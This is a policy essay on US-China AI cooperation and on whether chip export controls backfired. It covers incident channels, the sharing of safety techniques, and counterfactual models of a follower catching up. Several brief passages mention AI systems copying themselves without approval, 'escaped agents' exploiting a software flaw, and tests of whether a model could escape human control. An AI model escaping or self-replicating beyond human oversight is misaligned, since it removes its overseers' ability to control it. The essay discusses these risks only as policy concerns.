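Countries can agree in advance on what inspectors may see. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a set resolution. Inspectors counting processors in an AI data centre might also learn about its chips and security systems. Engineers are trying to design checks that work without detailed knowledge of the chips.

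Another danger of joint development is that a rival could build in a flaw that would later let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find faults. Openness would make the tools more secure, as it did with the ciphers that outsiders tested.

Verification therefore adds little capability and reveals a manageable amount of information, but much of it does not work yet. Methods for proving that software behaves as specified are inadequate for language models, and methods for measuring chip use are at an early stage. The chip methods would have to withstand physical tampering or rely on other checks, such as inspections of chip shipments. Sharing research on these tools would be a modest step, but any agreement on the pace of AI development would depend on that research.

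### Incident reports

Two governments can agree on how to report AI incidents without disclosing any. They would need to settle what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to report, and who receives which details. Writing these rules down reveals almost nothing and doesn't improve anyone's models. The agreement would also improve on existing public databases, which rely on news articles and so miss incidents that companies keep secret.

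The reports themselves are more sensitive, since even a partial one reveals something about what a country's models can do. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du compare disclosure to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone is safer if developers report their failures, but the developer that reports bears the burden and may show attackers where it is weak. Reciprocity could help, because a government that never sends warnings may stop receiving them.

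### Evaluation methods

Knowing how to test a model well can sometimes help make it more capable, although the testing itself does not. Evaluators try to find the most a model can do, and the techniques they use may be useful to anyone. For example, researchers found that language models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step". Developers have since built that instruction into some reasoning models.

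A developer who wants a model to have a dangerous ability can use a good test of that ability to measure progress. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids may also contain knowledge that a government would not want to share. Bucknall and colleagues recommend starting with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. This is safer, but it leaves out the abilities that worry governments most.

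Some testing tools are easier to share than the tests themselves. Inspect, a general framework for running evaluations published by Britain's AI Security Institute, need not include any secret questions. Rivals could also work together to prevent errors, such as inflated scores when a model's training data contained the answers. Letting a rival's experts test an unreleased model is much riskier, because it gives them access to the model itself.

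### Alignment techniques

Alignment techniques are methods for making a model do what its developers intend. Bucknall and colleagues do not rate them as a separate area, but they cite one, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as a warning. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. This can make the model safer, but it also improves its performance, so a country that shared the method with a rival that lacked it would be helping the rival build a better product.

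Other safety techniques might add much less to a rival's capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues mention methods that reliably reduce the risk of an AI copying or improving itself without human approval. A state could share such methods if they revealed nothing sensitive, and they would resemble the nuclear lock. But even a method that only restrains an AI may have commercial or military value if it makes customers or generals willing to use a system they had considered too unreliable.

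Bostrom's condition for sharing safety techniques, that sharing them should not reveal too much else, is therefore hard to apply. Governments would have to judge each technique separately, and they would disagree, because nobody knows how much a safety method will improve a model until someone tries it.

Researchers have collaborated on AI safety without waiting for governments to settle the issue. By 2017, Chinese researchers had overtaken British ones as Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers, although most American papers on the subject had no foreign co-author.

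### The September agreement

Governments have cooperated much less than researchers. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

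The Trump administration announced plans for its own talks in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Beijing that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Keeping dangerous models from terrorists and criminals is a promising subject for talks between rivals, since neither government gains if these groups obtain one.

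Xi's visit to Washington in September produced two short official texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
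| Incidents | A two-way communication channel for "SI incidents" | The same channel, for "AI incidents" |

The commitments are almost identical, and the most obvious difference is the name. Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and the state news agency Xinhua kept to "AI" in *Urgent* (2026). The quarrel over words is harmless in itself, but "superintelligence" normally means AI far beyond human ability, so officials who used the term literally could exclude every incident so far.

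Neither government defined what counted as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments had agreed to build a channel before agreeing on the protocol for using it, although Bucknall and colleagues consider the protocol the easiest part to share.

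### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

Bessent gave more detail in New York on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences.

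Bessent did not say which "best practices" he had in mind. Sharing them would give away little if they were advice on when to test a model or how to keep testers independent of the people who built it, but more if they included techniques for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In his words, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

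No written statement from the talks contains this understanding, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", with no mention of military operations. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but didn't describe any.

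On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a written joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was also narrower and clearer than Bessent's, because it is clear what counts as a decision to use a nuclear weapon. Nobody has said what counts as a "major" operation under Bessent's understanding, or whether an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in two seconds counts as involved.

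By 1 December neither government had published more detail. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) called the understanding on military decisions "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation. Public accounts of Shenzhen do not show whether the two sides exchanged any testing practices. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the December G20 summit in Miami.

### The sceptics' case

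Sceptics can point out that neither country could check whether the other kept the Shenzhen understanding. An inspector can count missiles, but would struggle to tell whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or merely accepted it. Both armies also have a reason to cheat, because every human check slows their decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies. Liao supports the understanding, but thinks it needs clear limits on which decisions humans must make, because commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine.

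A second objection is that each government may be using the talks to improve its position. In May, Bessent said that the discussions were possible "because we are in the lead". After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. In July, Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They also correctly expected Washington to tighten its controls anyway. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres.

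Countries and companies can use even technical standards against their rivals. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese companies pushed through international telecommunications standards that favoured them, which China could then apply to foreign firms. The researchers consider such misuse the exception.

The United States and China each tend to see the other as the danger. In September, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) described American complaints about "aggressive, malicious" copying of models, and Chinese complaints that the United States wanted a monopoly. Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. An American official who thinks the main risk from AI is a stronger China will see advice that makes Chinese AI more reliable as adding to that risk.

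### Cooperation without trust

Zhang and Du accept much of this but still favour cooperation. They argue that the United States can benefit from a narrow arrangement without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. Both countries want to contain an AI-driven cyberattack before it spreads through other countries, shared software and supply chains. They do not have to like each other to share this interest, just as the Americans who explained nuclear locks did not have to like the Soviet government.

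This reply is convincing for incident alerts because the country that receives one can often test it. If the United States tells China that escaped agents are using a particular software flaw, Chinese engineers can look for the agents and fix the flaw. The warning is useful even if they doubt that the escape was an accident. The United States also benefits if the agents would otherwise have spread back to American computers or led China to retaliate.

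The argument is much less convincing for military decisions. A promise to keep humans involved protects the other side only if the army that made it keeps it, and that army may gain by breaking it in a war. Generals could still keep a human in charge because they don't want their own weapons to misfire, but they would have that reason even without an agreement.

Some safety knowledge also passes between countries without diplomacy. Thorbecke cites an analysis showing that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. Chinese companies have since begun to publish more. Tencent released an 81-page report on Hy4 that included tests by outsiders, and DeepSeek commissioned a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. In September, China's government added loss of control to the risks in its safety framework.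 Thorbecke thinks self-interest explains part of this, because a ruling party obsessed with control has little reason to tolerate machines it cannot control.

American and Chinese developers can read each other's published reports without government approval. But companies choose what to include, and they are unlikely to disclose the failures that a rival would most need to know about. An incident channel could carry that information, but the two governments would first have to agree on when to use it.

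## What it means for a restriction to backfire

Since October 2022 the United States has withheld its best AI chips from China, and critics often say this policy has backfired. A restriction backfires if it leaves the leading country worse off, on a stated measure and at a stated date, than it would have been without the restriction.

A restriction that seems to have failed may still have helped the leader. Suppose the follower was 12 months behind when a restriction began and is nine months behind three years later. If the follower would otherwise have caught up completely, the restriction has given the leader nine months. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the restriction, which researchers call the counterfactual, so every claim that a restriction worked or backfired rests partly on an estimate.

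Whether a restriction backfires also depends on the alternative it is compared with. Few critics of the chip controls want free trade. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the controls' best-known opponent, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that "national security must set the boundaries", according to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*. Some policies fall in between, such as the American terms for selling Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) explains that these terms limit sales to China to half the number sold to American customers and give the US government 25% of the price. Controls could be better than free trade but worse than these terms.

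Supporters of controls may have a stricter policy in mind than the real one. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips together using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. The present gap between the two countries therefore reflects leaky controls and does not show what strict ones would do.

### Four claims that people treat as one

Someone who says that a restriction has backfired may mean any of four things.

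| Claim | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| The follower innovates more | Its research spending, new designs and efficiency | How much it would have innovated with normal access |
| The gap is smaller than it would have been | The lead in months, for models or for chips | The lead without the restriction |
| The leader's own industry weakens | Its firms' sales, profits and research budgets | The same firms without the restriction |
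| The leader loses influence over third countries | Whose chips, models and standards those countries use | What they would have used otherwise |

More innovation by the follower makes the leader worse off only if it leads to one of the other three outcomes.

Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, moves among all four. He writes that Huawei expanded its research once protected from foreign competition, that Chinese AI models kept improving, that American companies are losing revenue, and that people now download new Chinese models more than those of any other country. This is evidence of Chinese innovation, American losses and Chinese influence abroad, but it is little evidence of whether the gap is smaller than it would have been without the controls, because Castro compares China today with China five years ago. He expects the controls to create a stronger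 competitor in the long run, though he accepts that they delayed Chinese projects. His employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, gets some of its money from corporations.

The other claims also need a counterfactual. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, Fortune (2025) reported. China's government has also restricted purchases of some H200 chips, according to a company filing cited in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), so Nvidia might have lost some of those sales even if Washington had never acted. But Beijing may have become wary of American chips because Washington had shown it could cut them off, in which case the controls are partly to blame for these losses too.

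A restriction can also help the leader on one measure and hurt it on another. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes China's shortage of chips largely to the controls, and links that shortage to China's focus on cheap open-weight models. If this is right, the controls could be holding Chinese models back while encouraging China to spread them through poorer countries, where they may increase its influence.

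### More innovation with a wider gap

Suppose a restriction leaves the follower with a quarter of the chips it would have had, and the shortage drives its engineers to invent a way to train models with half the computing power. The follower can still do only half as much training as it could have done with all the chips and the old method, so it is further behind the leader than it would have been without the restriction.

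If the engineers publish their method and the leader adopts it, the follower gains no ground. The leader can now do twice as much with its own chips, so the follower is again at a quarter of its former strength relative to the leader. To narrow the gap, the follower would have to cut the computing it needs by more than a factor of four and keep the method to itself.

After DeepSeek's releases, Amodei predicted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that American and Chinese laboratories would both adopt DeepSeek's efficient methods and spend the savings on training better models. In May 2026, Anthropic accepted that Chinese laboratories were innovating, but said this had not made up for their lack of computing power.

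The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that the controls encouraged a Chinese industry independent of the West, but accepts that they have "undoubtedly bought time". A restriction can do both, and the leader may benefit from the delay for years before the new industry harms it.

### When the benefit runs out

The effect of a restriction can depend on when it is measured. In an illustrative case, a restriction immediately sets the follower back 12 months but makes it progress 15% faster from then on, because it builds its own industry. Each month the follower recovers 0.15 months of the lost ground, so the leader's benefit is gone after 12 ÷ 0.15 = 80 months. If the leader also slows by 5%, because its firms lose sales that paid for research, the benefit is gone after 12 ÷ (0.15 + 0.05) = 60 months.

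In general, if a restriction sets the follower back *d* months, but the follower then speeds up by a fraction *a* and the leader slows by a fraction *b*, the restriction stops helping after *d*/(*a* + *b*) months.

Suppose the leader starts six months ahead and would keep that lead without the restriction. The table gives its lead in months of progress at the original speed.

| Months since the restriction | Without it | With it | With it, if the leader slows by 5% |
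|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 24 | 6 | 14.4 | 13.2 |
| 60 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 80 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 120 | 6 | 0 | −6 |

If the leader keeps its speed, its lead shrinks from the first month, even though the restriction helps the leader until month 80. Between months 80 and 120, the restriction has backfired but the leader is still ahead.

Someone who expects the decisive period to come within five years can therefore favour the restriction, while someone who agrees on every number in the table but expects a contest lasting decades can oppose it. A person who is unsure can average the outcomes. If the decisive period is equally likely to come after two years or after ten, the restriction adds 8.4 months to the lead in the first case and removes six in the second, an average gain of 1.2 months. That average is a poor guide if falling behind would do much more harm than extending a lead would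 do good.

Whether a restriction has backfired depends on how the lead is measured as well as when. If the leader cares about its average lead over the whole period, and not just its lead at the end, the early gains offset later losses for longer. The average falls below what it would have been without the restriction only after 160 months.

Small changes in the assumptions also change the date a lot. If the follower speeds up by 5% instead of 15%, and the leader's speed stays the same, the benefit lasts 20 years. If the follower speeds up by 15% for only three years, it recovers 5.4 months and the leader keeps the other 6.6 permanently. Restrictions also take effect at different speeds. A ban on chips affects the follower's models sooner than a ban on the machines that make chips, because factories take years to build.

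Lifting a restriction may not undo its effects. Suppose the leader lifts one after 40 months, when it still gives the leader a six-month benefit. If the follower then regains the 12 months it originally lost but keeps its new industry and faster pace, the leader ends up six months worse off than if it had never imposed the restriction. A critic could therefore think the controls were a mistake in 2022 and still oppose lifting them now.

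### Amodei, Huang and the decisive years

The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* called the debate over when transformative AI will arrive "fundamental" in March 2025. If it were two or three years away, the paper argued, the controls could give America a strategic advantage. If it were a decade or more away, China would probably learn to make the chips itself by then, and the controls would have sped up that process. Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser when the controls began, and Tal Feldman drew a similar distinction in January 2026. According to Brookings' summary of their article, they favoured tightening controls as far as enforcement allows if superintelligence is achievable.

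In January 2025 Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips. If only America and its allies had that many, he argued, they would have a lead that might become permanent, because AI would help to build better AI. The political scientist Henry Farrell calls this way of thinking "the bet on AGI" in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. If the bet succeeds, the follower may never get the 80 months it needs.

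By June 2026, Amodei expected such AI within a year or two if progress continued. If the 12-month setback in the example had begun in October 2022, the benefit would run out in June 2029, or in October 2027 if the leader slowed. Most of the period Amodei named in 2025 falls before both dates, but his later forecast runs to mid-2028, after the earlier date. The example's numbers are invented, but they show how a one-year slip in a forecast can weaken the case for a restriction. Each tightening of the controls since 2022 may also have caused a new setback, with its own later break-even date.

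Huang argues partly that AI will take longer, but he also makes a case about the next few years. In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that those years were critical because AI models would soon be capable of serious cyberattacks. Huang replied that in that case developers everywhere should be building on American technology during that time. When Patel asked how this would prevent an attack, Huang said, "There's no guarantee either way." His answer concerned influence over third countries rather than the gap in models that Patel was asking about.

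He also disputes the size of the setback. He told Patel that China already had enough computing power to train a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and that its cheap energy let it make up for weaker chips by using more of them. If he is right, the controls bring America almost no benefit, now or later. Patel answered that China was estimated to produce about a tenth as much computing power as America, and that having more would let China train such a model sooner and run more copies of it.

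Patel also noticed a tension between Huang's claim that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China if it were free to compete and his claim that Chinese developers would manage without Nvidia. Huang replied that people settle for whatever they can get, which makes the two claims consistent. But if Chinese developers are settling for something worse, the controls are hindering them, so Huang's argument that Nvidia's chips are better weakens his argument that withholding them does nothing.

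Huang and Amodei even disagree about whether chip sales to China would help or hurt its chip industry. Huang says that a ban protects Huawei at home and helps it grow. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that selling chips would boost the Chinese industry, according to The Korea Times. The same month, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quoted him comparing the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Huang has called such comparisons lunacy.

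Each man's position suits his company. Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, while Mueller's *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* accuses frontier laboratories of backing controls to protect themselves from competition. Anthropic has less to lose than Nvidia from a break with China, since it had already stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies by the time Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate on its behalf. But Nvidia is also an investor in Anthropic, as eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) points out, so Amodei was criticising one of his company's backers.

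Expected AI timelines can change faster than policy. Brookings argued in February 2026 that AI progress had stalled and that the government could therefore loosen the controls. Two months later, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability alarmed governments. Brookings's forecast now looks wrong, but its conditional argument, that controls make less sense if superintelligence is far off, still holds.

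### Misreading the evidence

A follower can progress quickly under a restriction and still be behind where it would have been without it. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 therefore didn't prove that the controls had failed, although many people took it as proof. Amodei pointed out that DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, some of which it could have bought legally. He also thought its costs were roughly in line with the usual yearly fall in training costs. By his account, the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations.

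The opposite mistake is to take the follower's lag as proof that the restriction worked. China was behind in advanced chips before October 2022 and might have been behind in 2026 anyway. Amodei came close to this mistake when he wrote that DeepSeek's mixture of chips showed the controls were working, since it would otherwise have had only the best ones. This is a reasonable inference about chips, but it does not show how much better DeepSeek's models would have been without the controls. If supporters treat every Chinese lag as a success and every Chinese advance as a reason for tighter controls, no result can count as failure. Critics can likewise rule out success by blaming the controls for every Chinese advance and calling them futile whenever China obtains chips.

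People also credit or blame restrictions for things the follower had already planned. China's government announced its Made in China 2025 strategy and set up a national chip investment fund years before the controls. FDD (2025), a think tank that favours a hard line on China, concludes that the controls did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency but made that goal harder to achieve. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow the drive.

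A restriction may still have had an effect even if the plan came first. China launched a third round of its chip fund, worth $47 billion, in May 2024, and nobody knows how large it would have been without the controls. Macchiavelli, in *Back & Forth 5*, suspects that controls push China to break away from American technology faster, but acknowledges that there is little or no empirical evidence of how much. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman, replying in the same debate, think the controls have given America time, but say this is useful only if America invests and innovates in the meantime. In the illustrative case, the break-even date depends on how much extra speed the restriction causes. If the follower would have sped up by 10% anyway under its old plans, only the other five percentage points count against the restriction, and its benefit lasts 20 years instead of less than seven.

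## How restricted countries respond

A follower that loses access to foreign technology has a reason to build its own. The more this speeds up its development, the sooner the restriction stops helping the leader. Economists have measured this response most closely for a 2007 American rule that covered goods more ordinary than AI chips. The evidence on the chip controls is newer and harder to interpret.

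### The China Rule of 2007

In June 2007 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for certain goods with both civilian and military uses if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. Exporters risked fines for breaking the rule, and many could not tell which Chinese firms had ties to the army, so they avoided doubtful customers.

The draft rule listed 77 types of product. After public comments, officials reviewed each one's military uses, how much of it America exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere, then dropped 18 and kept 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only products from the 18, using the second group to estimate what would have happened to the first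 without the rule.

Their method is called difference-in-differences. If yearly patent applications rose from 10 to 16 in the first group and from 10 to 13 in the second, the method would attribute three of the six extra applications to the rule. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have grown alike. In simplified form, the equation is

outcome = β × (affected firm, 2007 or later) + firm effect + county-and-year effect + controls + error.

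The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms. The county-and-year effect removes anything that affected every firm in a county in a given year, such as a local subsidy. The controls allow firms that were already growing fast or doing more research to follow a different path. β is the estimated effect of the rule. The table shows results for 2000 to 2013, including research and development (R&D).

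| | Share of firms before 2007 | Change in that share | Change in the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported controlled goods from the US | 27% | −18.2 points | −89.5% |
| Imported controlled goods from any country | 53% | −10.1 points | −55.4% |
| Spent money on R&D | 32% | +3.6 points | +49.1% |
| Applied for a patent | 12% | +2.8 points | +41.3% |
| Applied for a patent related to controlled goods | 2% | +1.1 points | +65.1% |
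| Applied for a patent on something else | 12% | +2.9 points | +41.6% |
| Chinese suppliers: applied for a related patent | 2% | +4.4 points | +361% |

The affected firms could not fully replace the American goods by buying from other countries. They did more research on many subjects, while their Chinese suppliers concentrated on the controlled goods. The number of patents later granted also rose, which suggests the firms were not just copying, since Chinese law does not allow patents on technology that is already public.

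When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a comparison firm of similar size, growth and research record, patent applications still rose clearly, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. The affected firms' sales also fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%, relative to the comparison firms.

The supplier result needs more caution. The percentage increase is large because the starting number was close to zero. On average, the rule added about 0.07 related applications per supplier a year, or one a year for every 14 suppliers. The data on who supplied whom also come from 2014 tax invoices, the earliest available. A firm that learned to make a controlled product after 2007 was more likely to be selling it in 2014, so the sample may include too many successful firms.

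The study is good evidence that restricted firms innovate more, but it does not show that they caught up. A patent application describes an idea that a firm believes is new, but the firm may be unable to make the product, or to make it as well as an American company can. Liu and colleagues did not measure American progress, so the gap between the two countries could have narrowed or widened. Their method also cannot measure the total effect on innovation in China. If affected firms hired inventors away from comparison firms, the difference between the groups would grow even if China gained no inventors.

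The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the extra research made firms much more productive, or whether the benefits of the controls outweighed the drawback of stimulating Chinese innovation. In a less careful summary from Harvard Business School, *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge*, Blanding and Wen (2026) warn that such a strategy "may backfire" and that restrictions can spur the breakthroughs they aim to stop. Wen also co-wrote the study, but it counted patent applications and did not identify any breakthroughs.

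### French cotton and Chinese rare earths

Liu and colleagues cite two other cases that support the same conclusion. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018), the economist Réka Juhász found that a blockade during the Napoleonic Wars led France to adopt mechanised cotton spinning, with lasting effects on its industry. Britain led in this technology, but the blockade was largely Napoleon's attempt to keep British goods out of Europe, and French spinners gained because they no longer had to compete with British ones. The case supports Jensen Huang's argument that the chip controls protect Huawei from competition at home. It is weaker evidence that firms will invent substitutes for things they cannot buy, because the French only had to adopt a technology that already existed.

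In the other case, China was the leader, and in 2010 it cut its export quotas for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) found that the cuts led to new sources of supply and to more innovation in industries around the world that depend on these metals. So this kind of response does not require a government like China's. But the quotas affected buyers in many countries, any of which could develop an alternative that the others could use, whereas China has to replace restricted American chips mostly by itself. More innovation abroad also does not show that China lost its lead in rare earths.

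### Four years of changing rules

The chip controls of October 2022 were broader than the China Rule and covered some of the hardest products in the world to make. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists three US aims: to deny China high-end chips, to keep it from making its own with Western software and machines, and to keep it from building such machines with Western parts. The US government has since both tightened and loosened the rules.

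| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them |
| October 2023 and December 2024 | Tightened the controls |
| March 2025 | Blacklisted dozens more Chinese organisations |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again |
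| December 2025 | Allowed sales of the more powerful H200, in return for 25% of their value |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes the H20 decision of July 2025 as a quiet reversal. The H200 decision looked like a much bigger concession. The Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD between December 2025 and May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). They included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

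Very few H200s seem to have reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that the first ones took more than eight months to arrive because Beijing at first refused to let Chinese companies buy them. In November 2026 Nvidia was still selling only small amounts, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). For part of 2026, Beijing was doing more than Washington to keep H200s out of China, so it is hard to attribute everything that happened to Chinese AI that year to American controls, although the earlier cut-offs probably influenced Beijing's decision.

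### What China makes for itself

China has made the least progress with the most advanced chips. Manufacturers label each generation of chips in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer generation. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that the controls on equipment have effectively kept China from producing chips more advanced than 7 nm. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make newer chips. Chinese scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built such a machine, using parts from older ASML models and the help of former ASML engineers. Even if the machine works, China would still have much to do before it could use the technology to mass-produce reliable chips.

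China is making more AI chips. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, which are said to be comparable to Nvidia's H20. At least nine Chinese companies have shipped or received orders for more than 10,000 AI chips each. The research firm TrendForce expected Chinese chips to take 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. But that share can also rise because buyers can't get foreign chips, so it is a poor measure of how much computing power China has. Anthropic projected that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

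Some of the chips that count as Chinese also came from Taiwan. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make two million dies for its Ascend processors. The newer Ascend 910C uses two dies, so this would be enough for about a million processors. TSMC stopped production when it discovered the deception.

Chinese chips also have quality problems. FDD argued in 2025 that Huawei's chips had slower memory, weaker links between chips and less mature software than Nvidia's, so Chinese developers needed more chips and more electricity to do the same work. A year later, buyers reportedly waited up to six months for the large Chinese servers needed to run frontier models, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. Chinese companies still want American hardware. In October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered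 more than three million of Nvidia's new RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*.

China is much stronger in the older kinds of chips used in cars and appliances, and now has about half the world's capacity to make them. But Chinese-made chips of all kinds met only about 30% of the country's demand in 2025, compared with the government's target of 70%.

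### Did the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Shivakumar and colleagues say that the controls have "clearly accelerated" China's drive to replace foreign chips and equipment. Beijing had pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, they explain, but the companies resisted because foreign ones were better. The controls gave those companies their own reason to switch, since a factory that relies on an American supplier might suddenly be cut off.

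Before the controls, Chinese companies supplied about 10–15% of the chipmaking equipment bought in China. Their share rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. For etching and thin-film deposition machines, it reached 40%.

CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which uses data up to 2024, is much more sceptical. It traces China's plans for self-sufficiency back to 2006, before the 2014 investment fund with which FDD begins. A 2015 government roadmap set dated targets for Chinese equipment, including producing extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030. Naura, a leading Chinese equipment maker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the main controls.

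The industry's growth also did not follow the controls closely. R&D spending at the eight largest listed Chinese equipment companies rose extremely fast from 2015, but its growth slowed somewhat after 2021. CSIS plausibly suggests that the controls of 2018 to 2020 frightened Chinese companies into supporting local suppliers, who could still hire American experts and buy American parts. The controls of 2022 and 2023 cut off much of that help and could add little to Chinese enthusiasm for local suppliers, which was already close to its maximum. If this explanation is right, restrictions can speed up a rival at one stage and slow it down at another.

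Solar panels are the sceptics' best example. The United States put no export controls on the machines that make solar cells, yet China came to dominate both the cells and the machines. Naura makes equipment for both solar cells and chips. The biggest difference is that chip equipment is far more complex. Electric cars followed a similar course. Tesla began a major push into Chinese manufacturing in 2018 and worked closely with local suppliers, who now also sell to its Chinese competitors.

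These examples undermine the idea that America could have prevented a Chinese chip industry by continuing to sell to China, but the controls may still have affected how fast that industry developed. The solar comparison also leaves out how customers behave when they fear losing a supplier, which Shivakumar and colleagues give as the main reason for the change.

CSIS reports that Chinese leaders saw a turning point in April 2018, when the United States barred sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telephone equipment company. The next year, the memory-chip maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain, with more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers working on it full time. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it expected them. A comparison of China before and after October 2022 therefore misses part of the controls' effect,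 because some firms had already reacted.

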